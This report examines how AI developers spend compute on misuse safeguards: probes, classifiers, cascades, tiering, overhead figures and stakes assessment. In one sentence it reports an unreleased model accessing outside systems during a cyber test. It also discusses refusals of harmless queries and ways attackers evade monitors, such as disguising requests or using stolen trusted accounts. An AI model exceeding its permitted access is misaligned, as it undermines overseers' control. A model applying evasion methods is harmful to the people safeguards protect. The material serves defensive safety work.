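# Matching AI safeguard compute to the stakes of a deployment

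## Safeguard compute and the ways it can vary

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run software to catch people who try to misuse them, for example to get help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Most of this software also consists of neural networks and runs on the same kind of chips as the model. *Safeguard compute* is the computation a developer uses to detect or stop harmful use while a model is in use, not counting the computation that produces the answers. A developer can apply the same checks at the same strictness to every model, user and request (uniform guardrails), or use more safeguard compute where the stakes are higher. The stakes are the harm to expect if a safeguard fails, which depends on how likely misuse is, how severe it would be, and how much the model adds to what the attacker could do anyway.

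Two surveys of practice show where safeguard compute fits among other protections. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorted its members' measures into five families: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave well, detecting misuse and intervening, controlling access, and helping outsiders such as governments to defend themselves. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, covers filtering of training data, later training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. Nearly all safeguard compute belongs under detection in the Forum's scheme and under monitoring in GovAI's. Filtering data and training a model to refuse also take a great deal of computation, but this happens before release, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people then use the model.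 Checking a user's identity takes staff time and can try the user's patience, but it needs hardly any computation.

Developers stack these measures because each sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth. The 2026 edition found limited evidence on how well the stacked measures work across real uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose.

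### One request, step by step

A user who asks a chatbot why a respiratory virus is growing poorly in a laboratory culture may well work on vaccines. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, lists this sort of troubleshooting among the help that monitors restrict for ordinary users.

One safeguard is to train the model itself on examples of refusals. This takes no extra compute at the time of the request, and users don't wait for a separate check. The protection can depend heavily on how someone asks. On a test set of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, responded safely 94.3% of the time. On severe biology prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, it refused only 10.3% of the time. Astra scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two sets. Because the attackers targeted models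 of Sol's generation, Sol's low score exaggerates its weakness against ordinary users, but it explains why OpenAI also uses other safeguards. The company trains its refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

While the model works on the virus question, a probe can check it. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. The simplest probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and the weights w and constant b come from training. This takes thousands of multiplications per word fragment, compared with the billions that the model performs. The user notices nothing unless the score is high. In OpenAI's version, which it keeps for higher-risk uses, a high score pauses the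 text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to resume or block it. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing designs performed poorly on conversations much longer than those in the training data. The paper's redesigned probes informed the ones that Google now runs in Gemini.

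The check that uses the next most compute is usually a classifier, a separate language model smaller than the one it guards and trained to output the probability that a text breaks a rule. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include Google's ShieldGemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion. Such a classifier doesn't reuse the guarded model's activations, so it has to process the conversation itself. If the operator holds text back until the classifier has scored it, the user has to wait. If the classifier scores the answer while the user is reading it, the answer may stop partway through.

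Doubtful cases can go to second-model review, in which another language model reads the exchange and judges it. OpenAI uses a model it calls a safety reasoner to classify responses within a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. A reviewer that reasons in text uses more compute than a classifier that outputs one number, because it has to generate words as well as read the conversation.

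If the system decides that the virus question falls within a restricted category, it can block the answer or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. By the definition above, the weaker model's computation is not safeguard compute, because it produces the answer the user receives.

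After the model answers, the system may log the exchange. Logging takes storage but almost no computation, and its main drawback is the loss of privacy. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for traffic on its most capable class of models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately would miss the pattern. For example, someone might ask about a microbial culture today, an aerosol next week and a dose from another account, and each conversation would look unremarkable by itself.

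Offline monitoring reviews logs after the fact. Users don't wait for the results, so the checks can use more compute, and Anthropic has said that its offline classifiers are more powerful than its live ones. Offline monitoring can detect harm but not block it, though it can lead to later action against the account. OpenAI, for example, may monitor an account more closely, move it to stricter settings or ban it. Some flags go to human reviewers. The Forum considers them better than software at handling ambiguous cases, but they are slow and expensive, and users may object to strangers reading their work. Under Anthropic's new scheme for enterprises, the flags go to the customer's own staff.

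### Errors, thresholds and overhead

A classifier's score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score at which the system acts. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier flags 80 of the harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The flagged harmless requests are false positives, and the 20 harmful requests it misses are false negatives. At a lower threshold, the classifier flags 95 of the harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore catches 15 more harmful requests but adds 899 false positives, about 60 for each additional harmful request caught.

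The classifier uses the same amount of compute at both thresholds. Overhead is safeguard compute as a share of the compute used to serve the model unguarded. If answering a request takes one unit of compute and running the classifier on it takes a tenth of a unit, the overhead is 10%. If the same classifier guards a model that takes a fifth as much compute to serve, the overhead rises to 50%, so any overhead percentage needs to be stated with the serving compute it is based on.

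In this example, somebody knows which requests are harmful. Dual-use requests can serve beneficial or harmful purposes, and their text often doesn't show which purpose the user has. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could come from a chemist or a poisoner. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 and accepted the false positives. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained the classifier, and in August 2026 reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests.

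Changing a classifier's threshold trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, while a better classifier can reduce both. One way to improve a classifier is to use more compute, through a larger model or a second check. "More protection" can therefore mean more compute or a stricter threshold, and a developer can change either without the other.

### What protection can follow

Developers already vary both. They can base the level of protection on the model's capability, the subject of the request, the user, or the action that an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out work over many steps) is about to take.

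Capability is the oldest of these criteria in company policy. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common procedure in which developers test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, and apply stronger safeguards if it has. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and added new monitoring. It rated the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna one level lower and kept the previous generation's safeguards for them. Under this criterion, even a request for a cake recipe gets different safeguards on Astra than on Sol or Luna.

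When protection depends on the subject, the same model treats the recipe and the virus question differently. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). Anthropic also distinguishes between requests within a subject, partly by uplift, the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give. In its account of the cyber safeguards, Anthropic said that it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It puts flaws that those models can find in a lower-risk category, where it expects to allow many requests.

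Who the user is matters most when the text is ambiguous. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted organisations. This is an example of trusted access, in which a developer loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of trusted access, all of which ban activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. OpenAI also tightens safeguards, applying a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a single check that combines subject and user. The system sorts the generated content into a risk category, then checks whether the user has the verification required for that category.

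For agents, the choice of safeguards also depends on what the model can do. The instruction "delete the old records" is harmless in a conversation about databases but can be ruinous when the model has the database password. The Forum mentions human approval before an agent runs code as one control. OpenAI uses a second model to monitor Astra's tool use for actions the user did not ask for, such as destructive changes. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the user does not have to wait, but OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also says the monitor uses a significant amount of compute.

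### Cascades and tiers

Safeguard compute can also vary from one request to the next under a single policy. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic, and one that uses more runs only on what the first check escalates. Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers works this way, with a probe on every exchange and a stronger classifier on those the probe escalates. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

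If a small first check uses c₁ units of compute per request and passes a share e of traffic, the escalation rate, to a larger check that uses c₂, the average safeguard compute per request is c₁ + e·c₂. The classifier in the earlier example uses 0.1 units. If a probe that uses 0.001 units runs first and escalates 2% of traffic, the average is 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.003 units, an overhead of 0.3% instead of 10%. An escalated request uses about a hundred times as much safeguard compute as one that the probe lets through, even though the same probe, thresholds and rules apply to both.

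Tiering changes the rules themselves by giving each class, or tier, of models, subjects or users its own level of protection. Suppose the developer lowers the probe's threshold only for questions about viruses, so that 20% of them escalate. The average safeguard compute for those questions rises to 0.021 units, and some virologists now have to wait when they didn't before, even though their requests are no more suspicious.

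A pure cascade treats two requests with the same suspicion score alike, while a tiered system may treat them differently because one concerns viruses or comes from a verified penetration tester. Deployed systems mix the two approaches, sometimes in a single component. OpenAI's live misuse monitor starts with a fast classifier that determines whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, and sends those messages to the safety reasoner. An innocent question about viruses can therefore be escalated because of its topic. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm, so escalation depends on how suspicious a request appears.

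The low overhead of a cascade is evidence that screening everyone is practical, but it doesn't help decide whether virology should face a lower threshold than cooking. The two designs also differ in what an attacker must do. Getting past a cascade requires making a harmful request look innocent to the low-compute check, whereas with tiers it may be enough to enter a lenient one, for instance through a trusted user's stolen account, an attack OpenAI includes in its threat model.

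### Uniform or tiered protection

Developers can tier their safeguards, with more compute and stricter rules where misuse could do more harm, or they can protect every request alike. Severe harm is concentrated in a few subjects and in the most capable models, so an extra check there may prevent more harm than the same check on recipes and spreadsheets. Strict rules everywhere would also produce more false positives for people whose requests could hardly hurt anyone, and would block defenders and biologists from work that developers can allow only by verifying users. But tiers depend on judging the stakes correctly, and a developer may misjudge a model, a subject or a customer. If a cascade can screen all traffic for about 1% extra compute, tiers also save little computation, though the case for varying strictness remains. Attackers may also move to the least protected tier. FAR.AI, a research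 organisation, raises the same danger between companies in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers found some safeguards hardened and others quick and cheap to break, so an attacker stopped by one model could look for a weaker one. FAR.AI proposes a minimal standard for safeguards, which would still allow stricter tiers above it.

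## Measuring what safeguards cost

A developer has to know how much compute its safeguards use now before it can decide where to use more. Four AI companies published figures between February 2025 and November 2026, ranging from under 1% to 100%. The systems differ a great deal, but the companies also divided by very different quantities, so anyone who compares the percentages directly can easily rank the systems wrongly.

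### The published figures

The oldest figure comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which one classifier screened prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another screened its answers. Together they added 23.7% to the compute of the unguarded model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both figures come from the same company and concern similar arrangements.

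The same researchers compared safeguards that need less compute, giving each one's arithmetic as a percentage of the guarded model's. Separate classifiers of four sizes used 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6%. A simple probe used 0.1%, and a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, used 4.25%. The last two figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the guarded model's architecture confidential. All the safeguards in this comparison read only the prompt.

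Anthropic estimates that its 2026 successor system adds roughly 1% compute overhead on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on that system, reports 3.5%, calculated from a different base.

At the other end of the range, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that having a second language model check every interaction could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. This is a rough upper estimate, not a measurement. Their own cascade, a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about a fiftieth of the compute needed to run Flash as a classifier on everything.

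OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that judge text against a policy the developer writes. It also described Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they derive from, and disclosed that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it.

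The newest results come from Reflection AI, which develops the model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measures how much output a server loses when a probe reads every token, or word fragment, that Beam processes.

| Safeguard | Date | Guarded model | Published figure | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.7% more compute | Unguarded model | Anthropic |
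| Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 25% more inference cost | Unguarded model | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues |
| Simple probe on prompts | 2025 | Largest model in a Claude 3 Sonnet family | 0.1% more arithmetic (illustrative) | Guarded model | Cunningham, Peng and colleagues |
| Safety Reasoner | October 2025 | Some recent launches | Up to 16% | Total compute, including the safeguard | OpenAI |
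| Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | First-generation safeguard | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.0 (projection) | Roughly 1% more compute | Opus 4.0 traffic | Anthropic |
| Review by a comparable model | January 2026 | Any | Up to about 100% more cost | Unmonitored model | Kramár and colleagues |
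| Probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 2% | Flash classifying everything | Kramár and colleagues |
| Monitoring of the riskiest work | August 2026 | Several OpenAI systems | About 20% more compute | Only the work it covers | Constantin |
| Probe on a shared GPU | November 2026 | Beam | 4.8% less output | Four GPUs without the probe | Alfano and colleagues |
| Probe on an extra GPU | November 2026 | Beam | 0.6% less output | Four GPUs without the probe, although five now run | Alfano and colleagues |

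### What each percentage is a share of

The 3.5% figure is the easiest to misread. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list it as relative compute overhead, in a column where the first-generation safeguard is 100%, so the new safeguard uses 3.5% of the compute that the old safeguard used. Multiplying by the old safeguard's overhead gives the new one's overhead on the model: 0.035 × 23.7% is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's rough figure of 1%. The match is reassuring but inexact, because the 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the researchers' rebuilt version of the old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

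The 1% figure is also based on two models. Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, then reported what the overhead would be on Opus 4.0. It doesn't give the overhead for Sonnet 4.5, and that percentage would be higher if Sonnet uses less compute per request than Opus.

The paper's headline fortyfold reduction in compute uses yet another baseline, an intermediate design that used 50% more compute than the first generation. Measured against the first generation, the saving is about 29-fold. An updated classifier, running on newer and better optimised software, cut compute to a third by itself, so the cascade accounts for only part of the saving.

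OpenAI's figures of 16% and 20% probably represent almost the same overhead, although they describe different systems. The 16% is a share of total compute. If the total consists of serving and safety reasoning, then 16 units in every 100 go to safety and 84 to serving, so the overhead is 16/84, or 19%. In general, a share *s* of the total corresponds to an overhead of *s*/(1 − *s*). This conversion is a best guess because OpenAI doesn't define total compute. The 16% is also a maximum. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a relatively large amount of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

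The 20% applies only to the work that the monitoring covers. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add 2% to the company's total. A company that concentrates its safeguards on a few high-stakes uses can therefore truthfully publish a high figure for those uses or a low one for all its compute.

Overhead also depends on how often the probe escalates traffic to the second classifier, which uses nearly all the compute in a cascade like this. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If the average overhead at that rate is 1%, an escalated exchange of ordinary length has an overhead of roughly 18%. A biology company with 20% of its exchanges escalated would have an average overhead of about 3.6%.

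The doubling that Kramár and colleagues mention follows from the sizes of the two models. Processing one token takes about 2*P* arithmetic operations, where *P* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. A reviewer that reads every token once and writes very little therefore increases compute by about its own *P* divided by the guarded model's *P*. Suppose the guarded model is Beam, which uses 23 billion parameters per token. Of the reviewers that Alfano and colleagues tested, GLM-5.3 Flash uses 18 billion and would add 78%, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion and would add about 450%. So a developer with a small model and a large reviewer can use several times more compute for checking than for answering.

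Reviewing agents takes even more compute, because a reviewer that checks each step needs the earlier steps as context. Over 20 steps of equal length, it processes 210 steps' worth of text instead of 20. Servers can store and reuse much of the computation on text they have already processed. With 85% reuse, the rate that Alfano and colleagues assume, the review takes as much computation as processing 31.5 steps, still over 50% more than processing each step once. These ratios compare amounts of arithmetic and probably overstate the cost in money, since hardware can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

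### A probe on four GPUs or five

The probe that Alfano and colleagues built performs 688,384 operations per token, compared with about 46 billion for Beam, an arithmetic overhead of 0.0015%. On a working server, it cost much more than that. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs with SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and gave it a standard workload of agent sessions. In one arrangement the probe shared one of the four GPUs. In the other it had a fifth GPU to itself. Both arrangements held each token back until the probe had scored it. These are the results with 64 simultaneous users, where the figures per GPU follow from the published ones:

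| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total output | 100% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| Output per GPU | 100% | 95.2% | 79.5% |
| Median time for a full response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The paper's abstract gives the smallest available figure, the 0.6% throughput loss with the fifth GPU. If the four GPUs produce 1,000 tokens a second without the probe, or 250 each, then with the probe and the fifth GPU the total is 994, or about 199 per GPU, which is about a fifth less. To serve the same number of users, the developer needs 26% more GPUs, compared with 5% more under the shared arrangement. The paper notes that the extra GPU lowers throughput per GPU.

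The 0.6% is also hard to distinguish from zero, because results drifted by up to 1.4% between control runs with no probe. The 4.8% is a little high, because about 0.8 percentage points of it come from a slightly longer measuring window. At other loads, the shared arrangement lost as much as 8%.

Even so, the measured loss is about 3,000 times the arithmetic overhead. The operation count leaves out moving data through memory and between processors. The four GPUs also split the work of each layer, so if scoring delays one, the others may have to wait. For small safeguards, a developer needs to measure the loss on a real server, because the operation count is almost no help in predicting it.

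Users notice the delay more than the lost output. With a shared GPU, the median wait for the first token rises by a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median full response takes 18% longer. The fifth GPU reduces that 18% to 11%. Some delay remains because the server still waits for the scores.

#### Sharing the scorer

The fifth GPU lowers output per GPU mainly because it is underused. The loss would be smaller if it could score for several engines. An engine is one running copy of the model, here on four GPUs. If each scoring GPU serves *k* engines, and each engine has the same 0.6% loss, output per GPU is 0.994 × 4*k*/(4*k* + 1) of the original. It falls by 12% with two engines, 6.4% with four and 4.6% with six. By this measure, a separate scorer becomes better than sharing at six engines.

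Compute alone would allow far more than six. At a million tokens a second, this probe would need about 0.7 trillion operations a second, a tiny part of what a modern data-centre GPU can do. Data transfer is a tighter limit. The probe reads 5,120 numbers for each token, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so a million tokens a second would require 10 gigabytes a second. GPUs within one server can easily exchange that much, but an ordinary network between servers may be too slow. A probe that read all of the model's layers would multiply the traffic by the number of layers.

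Sharing would also require the engines to run the same model, or the scorer to hold a separate probe for each model. The scorer has to keep a running state for every open conversation and have spare capacity for when several engines receive long prompts at once. If it failed, all the engines that depended on it would have to stop or send out unchecked text. Alfano and colleagues tested one scorer with one engine, so the assumption that the loss stays at 0.6% still needs testing.

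### Costs that a compute figure leaves out

Two safeguards with the same overhead can delay users by very different amounts. When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared ways to check a prompt, a plain probe added no delay, and a small separate classifier could run at the same time as the model. A probe that first appends a question about harm to the prompt makes the user wait, because the guarded model must process the extra words. A cascade delays only the requests it escalates. When checking answers, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, but a separate classifier is always at least one step behind. OpenAI sometimes lets Safety Reasoner lag behind the conversation so that users don't have to wait, and can still intervene if the tool finds something unsafe.

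A compute figure also leaves out people's time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that monitor the company's internal traffic, from probes to automated investigation, followed by a human response. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's 2026 system, a service with a million exchanges a day would produce 500 flags a day. If staff spent ten minutes on each, the work would occupy about ten people full-time. A stricter threshold would produce more flags and so take more staff time.

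Some customers can't accept data retention. A law firm that isn't allowed to leave client documents on another company's servers for 30 days might take its business elsewhere, which would cost the developer the contract.

Most engineering costs come before launch. Reflection AI trained its probe on over a million labelled passages, and each label required several calls to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on long conversations raised training costs more than tenfold. Testing is also expensive. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's 2026 system, for bounties of up to $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier is perfect, so the developer also has to test everything that connects the classifier to the model.

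A developer can, to some extent, reduce engineering work by using more compute. A conventional classifier uses little compute per request, but needs thousands of labelled examples and retraining whenever the policy changes. Safety Reasoner takes the policy as input each time, so OpenAI can change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier, but every request uses more compute. If a classifier costs *F* to build and saves *d* on each request, it pays for itself after *F*/*d* requests. With a hypothetical building cost of $500,000 and a saving of a tenth of a cent per request, that is 500 million requests. A small service with changing rules may therefore do better with the safeguard that uses more compute per request. Accuracy also matters, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still classify content more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard.

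Refusing harmless requests drives away a developer's customers, and percentage changes in refusals, like those in compute, depend on the baseline. Anthropic reports that its 2026 system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original. That comparison uses the 0.38% figure from 2025, which was an *increase* in refusals rather than a total rate. It amounted to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. In production, the researchers' rebuilt version of the old system refused 0.073% of queries. The 2026 system's rate is about a third lower than that, and two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

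### A template for reporting cost

A useful report first gives the overhead relative to the unguarded model, then enough detail for readers to convert it to another baseline. The example column below describes Reflection AI's probe on a shared GPU with 64 users.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Type, size and what happens to text while it waits for a score | Probe with about 350,000 parameters; the server holds each token until it has a score |
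| Guarded model | Name, version and hardware | Beam 1.0 on four B300 GPUs |
| Coverage | Which traffic the safeguard reads, and that traffic's share of all serving compute | Every prompt and output token in a benchmark of agent sessions |
| Arithmetic overhead | Safeguard operations divided by those of the unguarded model | About 0.0015% |
| Hardware overhead | Extra GPUs needed for the same output, including any that only run safeguards | About 5% |
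| Escalation rate | Share of traffic that each stage passes on, and the overhead of an escalated request | No second stage |
| Delay | Median and slowest cases, for the first token and the full response | Medians rise from 288 to 385 ms and from 3.16 to 3.72 s |
| Uncertainty | Number and length of runs, variation between them, and results at other loads | Two 20-minute runs; controls drifted by up to 1.4%; losses of up to 8% at other loads |
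| Harmless traffic flagged | Rate at the threshold in use, and the kind of traffic | 5.4% of harmless test sessions, at the setting the paper highlights |
| Running costs outside compute | Staff hours per million requests, and how long the developer keeps data | None in a benchmark |
| One-off costs | Labelling, training, testing, and what a new model or policy requires | Over a million labelled passages; a new probe for each model |

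A developer that varies protection with the stakes should complete the template once for each tier and state each tier's share of serving compute, because a single average doesn't show how protection is distributed. For example, if all requests take equal compute to serve, an overhead of 20% on the riskiest 10% of traffic and 1% on the rest averages 2.9%. A uniform overhead of 2.9% would have the same average but give the riskiest traffic about a seventh as much safeguard compute.

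## Assessing the stakes of a deployment

A developer that wants to use more safeguard compute where misuse could do more harm must first estimate that harm. It starts by naming a likely attacker and what that person might do, then measures what the model can do and checks what the attacker could already do with weaker tools. Next it estimates how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could undo it, and finally it assigns a level to the stakes. The same steps work for a whole model, a subject such as cybersecurity or a single request, though a single request offers much less evidence.

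If the safeguard fails, the expected extra harm is A × (q₁ − q₀) × H, where A is the number of attackers who would get through, q₁ is each attacker's chance of success with the model's help, q₀ is that chance with other tools alone, and H is the harm from each success. The difference q₁ − q₀ is the uplift. With ten attackers, success rates of 15% and 5%, and $2 million of damage per success, the expected extra harm is $2 million. If someone then releases a free model that raises q₀ to 14%, that figure falls to $200,000, although the guarded model hasn't changed.

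H depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. A company with good backups can recover from many ransomware attacks, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it spreads. Dollar figures are a better measure of theft than of deaths, and most developers' safety policies describe levels of risk in words.

### Capability thresholds for models

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of them tie stronger protection to capability thresholds. The table gives three companies' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These come from the policy versions that the comparison listed in December 2025, which were version 2.2 for Anthropic, version 2 for OpenAI and version 3.0 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's thresholds in the table cover only biological and chemical threats.

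| Level | Who gets the help | What the model adds | Baseline in the definition | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | None given | Stronger deployment safeguards and security |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources | A substantial boost, for example through new weapon designs | None given | A further upgrade of both |
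| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Robust safeguards before deployment, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production cycle without human help | None given | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy |
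| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | Deployment safeguards and security for the model's weights |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use a fixed baseline, so a model can cross their thresholds even if a free model already gives attackers the same help. A baseline that moves with the market, like q₀ in the formula, comes closer to measuring the harm that one developer can prevent by itself. But if every developer uses a moving baseline, each can relax its safeguards because the others have released something similar. The total risk then rises even though no single release adds much. A fixed baseline avoids that, but it leads developers to guard information that attackers can get elsewhere.

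The thresholds classify attackers mainly by training and resources, an approach that may be out of date for cybercrime. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly how well someone coordinates the work, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may leave out the most careful attackers.

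None of these thresholds specifies how much safeguard compute a developer should use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A critique of that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

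OpenAI had to work out that response in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run because an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company was preparing another version of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, by which it means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

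### An outside test of the "Critical" rating

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this kind of ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, following many standard defensive practices. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

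AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

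AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. This is the right condition for judging stakes, which are the harm to expect if a safeguard fails, but the results can't show how the public versions would behave. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

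Other features of the test probably made the attack easier than a real one. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is above about 78%. However, OpenAI's description of Critical refers to many well-protected systems, and repeated attacks on one network are weak evidence about others.

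The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a suite called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite. Together the two evaluations make the Critical rating credible, but it remains unclear how Astra would do against the best-defended targets.

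At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks of this length, so one person could attempt many at once if the safeguards failed.

To estimate uplift, the developer also has to know what attackers can do without Astra. Open-weight models are the natural comparison because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes an AISI comparison in which open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones and about four months on the headline measure. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, the lag was six to ten months. A long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

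If a lag of four to seven months also held for Zero Energy, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. Still, a developer that measures uplift against current tools should put a review date on its rating, because that baseline can change. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology and chemistry by using 2021 tools as its baseline.

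### Subjects within a model

A model rated Critical for cybersecurity still gets many questions about unrelated subjects such as cooking, so the developer also has to rate subjects by risk. Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers use, which divide cybersecurity into four levels of risk.

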